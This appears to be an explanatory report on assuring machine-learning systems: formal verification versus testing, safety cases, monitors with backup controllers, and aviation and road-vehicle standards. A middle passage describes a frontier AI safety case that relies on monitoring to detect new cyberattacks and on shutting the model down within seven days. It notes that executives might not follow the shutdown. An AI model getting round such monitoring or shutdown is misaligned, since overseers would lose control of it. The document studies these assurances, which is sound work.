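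For the city network trained only in clear weather, the average steering change was 69% of the limit at full fog but 101% at $s = 0.41$. For low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at $s = 0.60$. Checking only the rendered conditions would have missed both violations. Ghalan and colleagues argue that these intermediate violations explain why the car left its lane. However, the car left its lane at full strength, where the average steering change was within the limit, so this measure must not capture everything that made the car leave its lane. Nobody has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

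The problem may be the averaging over the lap. If the steering is off by twice the limit for 1.85 seconds and correct everywhere else, the car leaves its lane by the study's own formula. But the error affects only one or two of the 133 positions on the city road, so it raises the lap average to at most about 3% of the limit. A certificate may also leave little margin. In the one certified city case, the car used its entire 2.19 feet, partly because the certificate does not account for errors that the network already makes in clear weather.

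Blended images may not look like real intermediate weather either. In the standard formula for fog, light from an object fades exponentially with distance. Suppose full fog lets through half the light from 20 metres away and a sixteenth from 80 metres. Fog of half that density then matches a blend of $s = 0.59$ at 20 metres but $s = 0.80$ at 80 metres, so no single value of $s$ fits the whole image.

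The proof therefore covers every blend of the paired images at the chosen positions. These positions are sampled about 14 metres apart, and the images come from a simulator. A car that had drifted sideways would see different images. Whether a certified network stays in its lane has to be tested, and the study has six cases on each of two roads.

Ghalan and colleagues also stress that ten strengths at each of 133 positions would give $10^{133}$ combinations, too many to drive or sample. Because an average has a separate term for each position, a tester could still find the worst combination by running the network on 1,330 images and picking the most extreme result at each position. The proof adds certainty about the strengths between the ten, which is a real advantage, but a much smaller one than checking $10^{133}$ combinations would be. At present, the method may be most useful for choosing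 which conditions to drive next, starting with half-strength fog and low sun.

### Choosing a method

The table compares formal verification with the main kinds of testing. Random testing here includes tests drawn from the operational profile and random changes to a single input.

| | Formal verification | Random testing | Guided search | Rare-event estimation | Deployment simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
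| Claim supported | No input in a stated set fails | Failure probability is at most $p$ in the sampled distribution | This failure exists, or this search found none | Estimate of a small failure probability | Forecast of how often known misbehaviour will occur |
| Access needed | Weights and architecture | Ability to run the system and judge its outputs | A simulator the tester can control; weights help | A simulator with known probabilities, or a way to sample prompts; sometimes weights | Past conversations and the new model |
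| Scale | Small controllers; some image networks over small sets | Any size, but about $3/p$ passes | Any system that runs fast enough | Any system that runs fast enough | The largest language models, for behaviours more common than about one in 200,000 messages |
| Main assumptions | The property expresses safety; the verifier and its arithmetic are sound | Tests are independent and resemble real use | The score leads towards failures | The method can reach every important kind of failure | Future use resembles past use; the grader is reliable |
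| Adversaries | Covers every change in the set and none outside it | Little protection, except with randomized smoothing | Can imitate an attacker, without a guarantee | Little protection, since attackers change the distribution | Misses attacks that are not in past conversations |
| After retraining | Run the proofs again, in seconds to hours | Start again, unless old evidence carries over | Retry old failures, then search again | Repeat the estimate, perhaps from the old proposal | Replay the conversations again |
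| Typical way of being wrong | A true proof of the wrong property | Tests that differ from real use | Treating an empty search as proof of safety | Missing a whole group of failures | A simulated environment that differs from the product |

The best argument for formal verification is that its results do not depend on how often each situation occurs. A drone's failure rate may change when it moves to busier airspace, but a proof over all distances and angles in the operational domain still holds. The proof also covers inputs chosen by an attacker, as long as they are in the verified set. Verification is also quick to repeat when the network is small. Developers who retrain the collision-avoidance networks can recheck all ten properties within minutes, whereas testing a new version of a car may take millions of miles of driving.

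Formal verification suits small networks with a few physical inputs and clear numerical limits, such as collision-avoidance advisory systems, simple flight controllers and predictors of engine wear. It also suits a small safety monitor that can override a larger network.

Unlike formal verification, testing can reveal a failure that nobody thought to specify. A test drive might show that the car stops for its own reflection in a shop window, but a verifier that checks the steering angle will not. Testing also covers the sensors, software, arithmetic and surrounding traffic together, without requiring equations to describe them. Most of the evidence for perception networks, complete vehicles and language models has to come from testing, because the important properties have no formula or the network is too large to verify.

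Different kinds of testing suit different stages and systems. Guided search is most useful during development, when engineers can fix the failures it finds, and it works on almost any component with a usable simulator. Rare-event estimation suits systems for which engineers have a well-tested model of the surroundings, such as a model of aircraft encounters. Random testing is the best choice where failures are common enough to count, or where engineers need a bound that does not depend on guessing where the failures are. Deployment simulation suits chatbots with a large record of recent use.

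A proof can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a verifier has ruled out a certain failure in situations that make up 99% of the operational profile, and testers want to show that its overall probability is at most $10^{-6}$. The failure can then occur only in the other 1% of situations, so it is enough to show that its probability there is at most $10^{-4}$:

$$0.01 \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$$

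By the 3/p rule, that takes about 30,000 passing tests from the unverified situations, instead of 3 million from the whole profile. This smaller number is enough only if the proof and the tests use the same definition of failure and the unverified situations make up no more than 1% of use. Engineers can check both conditions for a collision-avoidance network but neither for a pedestrian detector, because no proof yet covers 99% of the images its camera will record.

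## How the evidence is used in safety cases and certification

Before a regulator lets a drone fly with the collision-avoidance network, someone has to combine evidence as different as proofs about single outputs, ten million simulated encounters and a few test flights. A safety case is a written argument that combines such evidence. It starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly.

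Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for the UK's defence research laboratory, covering autonomous systems that use machine learning. In their notation, each step of an argument can have a side claim that explains why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. A complete side claim makes the step deductive, so any doubt must be about the claims themselves, where reviewers can examine it. They use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim or a step.

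### A safety case for the collision-avoidance network

Suppose an operator wants to fly drones over open country, and the authority accepts at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ near mid-air collisions per encounter (a limit made up for this example). Dong and colleagues suggest requiring a new system to be at least as safe as existing systems or human operators. Here the networks would have to match the score table's rate, but the 95% upper limit from their simulations, $1.515 \times 10^{-4}$, is slightly above that rate.

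A short safety case might look like this:

- Top claim: the drone's collision avoidance is acceptably safe over open country.
  - At most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of real encounters end in a near mid-air collision.
    - In simulation, the rate is at most $1.52 \times 10^{-4}$. Evidence: 1,451 near-collisions in 10 million encounters.
    - The real rate is at most 1.3 times the simulated one. Evidence: local radar tracks, sensor tests and trial flights.
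  - The networks on board never advise "clear of conflict" when a fast intruder is very close and dead ahead.
    - The property holds for the network files. Evidence: a verifier's proofs.
    - The on-board computer gives the same advice as those files. Evidence: a comparison on sample inputs.
  - Side claim: a drone that meets both requirements is acceptably safe. Evidence: a hazard analysis.

Some of these steps are deductive. For example, $1.52 \times 1.3$ is just under 2, so the two claims about rates imply the limit for real encounters. The inductive steps are:

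| Evidence | Conclusion | Doubt that could defeat the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,451 near-collisions in 10 million simulated encounters | The simulated rate is at most $1.52 \times 10^{-4}$ | An unlucky sample, or repeated random seeds that make many encounters identical |
| Radar tracks, sensor tests and trial flights | The real rate is at most 1.3 times the simulated one | The operator starts flying near an airport, or pilots react to drones in ways the simulator lacks |
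| The verifier reports a proof | The property holds for the network files | A bug or rounding error in the verifier |
| Sample inputs give matching advice | The on-board computer always gives the same advice as the files | An engineer shortens the weights to save memory, and the advice changes on untested inputs |
| The hazard analysis finds no other serious danger | The two requirements are enough | Two intruders arrive at once, and turning away from one leads towards the other |

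The comparison between simulation and reality is probably the weakest step. The operator could avoid it by counting near-collisions in real flights, but by the 3/p rule that would take at least 15,000 real encounters without a near-collision. The part of the case with a proof also depends on inductive steps to extend the result from the network file to the computer running it in flight.

### A missing premise

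Engineers can check the deductive steps in a safety case by machine. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, did this for a pedestrian detector that draws boxes around people in camera images. Because some boxes were too small, they added a step that enlarges every box. In their example, making each box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high was enough to cover every pedestrian label in the training images.

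The first argument assumed that the enlarged boxes cover all the labels in the training images and that those images faithfully represent the conditions in which the car will drive. The intended conclusion was that the enlarged boxes will cover every pedestrian on the road. The proof failed until it included a third assumption, that the labels themselves cover the pedestrians. If a labeller draws a box that leaves out someone's arm, a detector can cover the label and still miss the arm.

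An assessor who was 100% confident in both original premises might therefore have been 100% confident in the conclusion too, although it did not follow from them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a confidence figure calculated from the premises is only an upper bound unless someone has checked the logic.

Their proof does not make the inductive part any stronger. They express "faithfully represent" as a rule that any behaviour found in all the training images also occurs in all images on the road, and admit that this rule is extremely strong. Taken literally, it is almost certainly false. Every training image has the property of being in the training set, so the rule would imply that the car never sees a new image.

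### When an inductive step is strong enough

Assurance 2.0 is Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied it to an argument that a language model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. They used an inability argument, one based on the model lacking the ability to cause serious harm, and expected more capable models to need other kinds of argument.

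One part of the case concerns new types of attack that nobody can test for in advance. The claim is that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support this: monitoring detects the attack within one day, the developer revises the safety case within five more, and the model goes offline within one more. The seven-day limit follows deductively from these claims and a side claim that there is no delay between the stages.

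The evidence for the last stage is a successful practice shutdown, which supports the claim only inductively. The side claim is that the practice was representative of a real emergency. The defeater is that executives might not follow the procedure when a shutdown would cost them a lot of money.

Barrett and colleagues judge such arguments by a standard called natural language deductivism. An argument counts as sound if all its deductive steps are valid and every inductive step passes a preset threshold of probability or credibility. Once a claim passes, assessors treat it as true and reason from it deductively. Assurance 2.0 sets no general threshold, because the right one depends on how much harm a failure could do.

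A high probability after seeing the evidence is not enough, since the assessor may have been nearly certain already. Assurance 2.0 therefore also considers how far the evidence $E$ changes the probability of the claim $C$. Two of its measures are

$$\text{Keynes} = \log\frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}, \qquad \text{Eells} = P(C \mid E) - P(C)$$

If a test raises an assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, the Keynes measure (using natural logarithms) and the Eells measure are both 0.05. If it raises confidence from 10% to 95%, the measures are 2.25 and 0.85, respectively. The measures can also disagree. An increase from 0.1% to 1% gives a Keynes value of 2.30, the highest of the three, although the claim remains very improbable. Assessors therefore need to use more than one measure.

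New evidence raises confidence in a claim most when that evidence would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose an assessor is 70% sure that the drone meets its limit. The same simulator would probably pass the drone again either way, say with probability 99% if it meets the limit and 97% if it doesn't. Another simulated pass would then raise the assessor's confidence only to 70.4%. If a drone that meets the limit would pass a flight trial 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would pass 30% of the time, a pass would raise confidence from 70% to 88%.

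Assurance 2.0 also includes a search for defeaters. Developers want their system to pass, so Barrett and colleagues recommend that people from outside the team, and later from outside the company, try to refute the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile-defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Until a defeater is resolved, every claim that depends on the disputed one counts as unsupported. Developers can remove the doubt, change the system or the argument, or accept a minor doubt as a residual risk after assessing how much harm it could cause.

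That last option is hard to apply to new types of cyberattack. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee these attacks. If the monitoring is in doubt, the developer must assess the risk of missing attacks it cannot yet describe.

### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of calculating confidence in the seven-day claim. The calculation has seven inputs, one for the side claim about delays and two for each of the three stages (the evidence and its own side claim). The product method multiplies the probabilities, which is correct if the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the chances that each claim is wrong:

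$$P(C) \ge 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7} (1 - p_i)$$

With probabilities they chose for illustration, the product method gave 20% and the sum-of-doubts method gave zero. For either method to reach 95%, each input would need a probability of about 99.3%. They consider this extremely hard to achieve, and a complete safety case has many more claims than this example.

Part of the difficulty comes from the method, because both formulas treat every smaller claim as necessary. The model would still be offline in time if detection took two days and revision took three, so the figures are better read as lower bounds on the probability of the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts bound holds however the claims are related, although Barrett and colleagues state that it needs independent claims. A more serious problem is that dividing an argument into more steps lowers the figure, even when the extra detail makes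 the reasoning easier to check. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust for this by hand, which makes the result more subjective.

Critics doubt that any such calculation is useful. A review by Graydon and Holloway found that published methods can give implausible results and that their inventors usually illustrate them with examples instead of testing them. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 calculates numbers only after assessors have judged the argument sound, and that its formulas are conservative. But they say the absolute values mean little and recommend using the numbers to compare arguments. Of 19 people interviewed who work on safety cases, 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

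Barrett and colleagues tried to get the inputs in a more repeatable way by prompting 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play experts such as economists and policy analysts, and to revise their estimates after being shown each other's answers. The panel estimated a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage a shutdown. Over ten repetitions, the estimates for all the defeaters had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

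This shows that the procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. On 100 questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus: its probabilities were closer to the actual frequencies. This is only modest support, because a forecaster who knew nothing about any particular question would also be well calibrated if they always gave the average frequency.

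The numbers are still useful for finding the weakest step. In the drone example, an assessor who is only 80% sure that the real rate is at most 1.3 times the simulated one should work on raising that confidence before improving the proofs.

Confidence in the argument also limits what a claimed failure rate means. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that near-collisions happen in at most $2 \times 10^{-4}$ of encounters, and thinks that even if the argument is wrong, the rate is at most one in 100. The overall probability of a near-collision is then at most

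$$0.95 \times (2 \times 10^{-4}) + 0.05 \times 10^{-2} = 6.9 \times 10^{-4}$$

More than two thirds of this comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so lowering the claimed rate would help much less than reducing that chance.

### Sorting the evidence by cause

A safety case also needs evidence about different parts of the process that leads to an accident. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes this process as a chain. A fault in development, such as a gap in the training data, leaves the network with a weakness. An input such as a pedestrian in dark clothes then exposes the weakness and causes a wrong output. If nothing corrects the output, the system acts unsafely.

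Burton sorts evidence into four categories, which cover most of the methods discussed so far:

| Category | What it examines | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the complete system fails | Random tests, road miles, rare-event estimates |
| Weaknesses of the network | Which inputs cause wrong outputs | Formal verification, robustness measurements, guided search |
| Measures during operation | Whether something catches a wrong output in time | Monitors, comparison with radar |
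| Measures during design | Whether developers have removed the causes | More varied training data, a narrower operational domain |

Direct measurement is the evidence closest to a safety case's top claim, but it is rarely enough to show that a failure rate is very low. Evidence about weaknesses can reveal dangers that an average does not show. For example, a car's tracking software might cope with two missed images of a pedestrian in a row, but not three. Consider two detectors that each miss 1% of images. If the first detector's misses are independent, it misses any particular three images in a row with probability one in a million. If the second has a 90% chance of missing an image after missing the previous one, the probability is $0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.9$, or about 0.8%.

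The step from this evidence to the conclusion that the failure rate is acceptable remains inductive. Burton calls it a "leap of faith" that engineers should make as small as possible, but gives no way of measuring it. He asks researchers who propose a safety measure to show that it both improves some property of the network and reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Neuron coverage, for example, has not met that standard.

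### Monitors and backup controllers

A monitor watches the network during operation and hands control to a simpler backup when it detects danger. If the network fails dangerously with probability $p$ per encounter, the monitor catches a share $c$ of these failures in time, and the backup fails with probability $b$ when it takes over from a failing network, the overall failure probability (ignoring false alarms) is

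$$p\left[(1-c) + cb\right]$$

With $p = 10^{-3}$, $c = 0.99$ and $b = 0.01$, this comes to $2 \times 10^{-5}$, 50 times lower than for the network alone. Burton calls $c$ the diagnostic coverage and wants engineers to establish it separately for each kind of error. Plausibility checks may catch the error when a pedestrian appears in a single image and then vanishes, but detecting a pedestrian whom the camera network never reports may require a second sensor, such as radar.

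A monitor does not automatically reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the target is $10^{-6}$ failures per encounter, the network's failure probability is $10^{-3}$ and the backup never fails. The monitor must then catch 99.9% of the network's failures. By the 3/p rule, testers would need to observe about 3,000 failures, all of them caught, to show this. Producing that many failures would take about 3 million encounters, the same number needed to test the $10^{-6}$ target directly.

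If engineers can verify the monitor and backup by proof, the safety argument needs no claim about how good the network's outputs are. For the proof, they define a set of situations from which the backup can always avoid an accident, and have the monitor switch to the backup before the system leaves that set.

For example, suppose a drone and an intruder fly straight at each other at 200 feet per second each. A backup that turns at 3 degrees per second takes about ten seconds to move the drone 500 feet sideways. The distance between the aircraft shrinks by nearly 4,000 feet in that time, so the monitor must switch to the backup before they are that close. A monitor that waited until they were 2,000 feet apart would detect every dangerous situation but act too late.

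This calculation assumes that the intruder flies straight and that the sensors are right. If the monitor and the network use the same sensor, and it places the intruder 3,000 feet too far away, both can fail together. Engineers therefore have to show that:

- the monitor switches early enough, including delays in the sensors and computer
- the backup is safe from every situation in which it might take over
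- the monitor, backup and network do not fail for the same reason
- false alarms are rare or harmless.

False alarms matter because the backup can also cause accidents. If the monitor interrupts a good network in one encounter in ten, and the backup causes a near-collision in one in 1,000 of those cases, false alarms add $10^{-4}$ to the failure rate.

A monitor can also check whether the system is still in its operational domain. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. Levy and Perl suggest that a car should make a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop, when it meets conditions its tests didn't cover. The engineers must then show that the monitor recognises unfamiliar conditions, which can be as hard as recognising a pedestrian.

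### What aviation authorities accept

Aviation's target of at most $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per flight hour applies to aircraft functions such as flight control. Nobody can test software enough to show that it meets this target, so authorities accept evidence about how developers built and checked it. The software standard DO-178C requires more work when a failure would have worse consequences. Software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet the strictest level, Level A, but the standard does not assign a failure rate to any level.

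Certification therefore includes a large inductive step, from a careful development process to the conclusion that the software is very reliable. Levy and Perl support this step by stating, based on a 2011 source, that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft resulted from a failure in software certified under this standard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe.

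Neural networks have no comparable record, and DO-178C's method of tracing code to requirements does not work for learned weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). A drone that follows a network's advice without a pilot would probably fall outside both levels. In a 2026 discussion paper for directors of civil aviation, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, including robustness tests, performance monitoring, and checks that the data are representative.

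EASA's formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA published it for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

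The matching industry standard, called ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE International, sets out a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, the two organizations' joint committee aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists it as under development.

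According to a US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), uses such as collision avoidance have great potential, but engineers are still unsure how to certify them with confidence.

### Standards for road vehicles

ISO 21448, a standard for cars, covers dangers that arise when nothing is broken, such as when a working camera and an error-free program together fail to recognise a pedestrian. Burton explains that manufacturers must set a numerical acceptance criterion for each safety goal, then choose validation targets, which are test results that would be evidence that the criterion is met. Cheng and colleagues note that the standard provides only a high-level method and leaves the choice of evidence to engineers.

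ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on machine learning in road vehicles, including how to choose training data and monitor systems in use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a wider move towards judging outcomes instead of prescribing in detail how to build a system. This approach suits new technology but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

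In many countries, manufacturers need type approval before they can sell a car, and approval depends partly on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but they must state what the simulator covers, show that it is valid for the scenarios concerned, and compare its results with physical tests. UN guidelines for testing automated driving also call for checks that a simulator is accurate, correctly programmed and suitable for its purpose. A simulator found suitable for testing lane keeping may be unsuitable for testing pedestrian detection.

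ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part distinguishes statistical, formal and empirical methods, and its second describes how to use formal methods. An engineer can use the standard to choose and document a robustness test, but it does not set the failure rate that a braking system must achieve.

### Levy and Perl's proposal

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage process. First, a regulator publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes to which it applies. The developer then uses RoMA and gRoMA, which estimate failure rates by randomly changing inputs, to show that the network's failure rate stays below that limit.

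The first stage is a good idea because it makes someone take responsibility for deciding how much risk is acceptable before a developer sees the test results. It also stops the developer from quietly choosing a limit that its product happens to meet. Levy and Perl compare the decision to setting speed limits, under which society accepts some deaths in return for faster travel.

They illustrate the second stage with an automatic braking system that recognises pedestrians. The authority sets a total limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour and divides it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. If $\omega_i$ is how often condition $i$ occurs, the requirement is

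$$\sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure} \mid \text{condition } i) \le 10^{-9}$$

However, they report no measurements from a braking system, so the case study explains the procedure but does not show that it works.

The units also differ, because the limit is per hour and RoMA estimates the share of changed copies of an image that a network gets wrong. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and missing one may be harmless even though missing 20 in a row is not. Converting RoMA's estimate into an hourly rate requires a model of the tracking software, the brakes and the traffic, and the proposal does not include one.

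The required sample is also too large to test in practice. Levy and Perl recommend planning the test with Hoeffding's inequality, which for a tolerance of $10^{-9}$ requires so many images that checking them at a million per second would take about 73,000 years.

A network could pass the test and still have an obvious fault, because gRoMA leaves out images that the network misclassifies before they are altered. Levy and Perl also propose that developers retrain a network that fails and test it again. Repeated attempts raise the chance of approving an inadequate network, as with the controllers that Curcio and colleagues retrained, so an authority would have to limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter each time.

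Much of the proposal could be kept with a different test. For a limit such as one failure in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, the authority could draw 30,000 independent encounters from the operational profile and require the complete braking system to pass them all. This would avoid RoMA's assumption about the shape of the distribution and include pedestrians whom the network misses from the start. The authority would still need a representative sample, and it still could not feasibly test limits near $10^{-9}$.

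### The EU AI Act

Levy and Perl intend their certificate to help developers comply with the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but sets no maximum failure probability. When they wrote, the EU was still discussing a delay to the high-risk requirements. The delay took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

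Most of the EU AI Act's requirements, including those for accuracy and robustness, do not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Instead, the EU is to take them into account in its vehicle and aviation rules, which is why its aviation safety agency, EASA, is writing its own specifications. A certificate for an automatic braking system would therefore have to satisfy the authorities that approve vehicles, even if it met the Act's general requirements.
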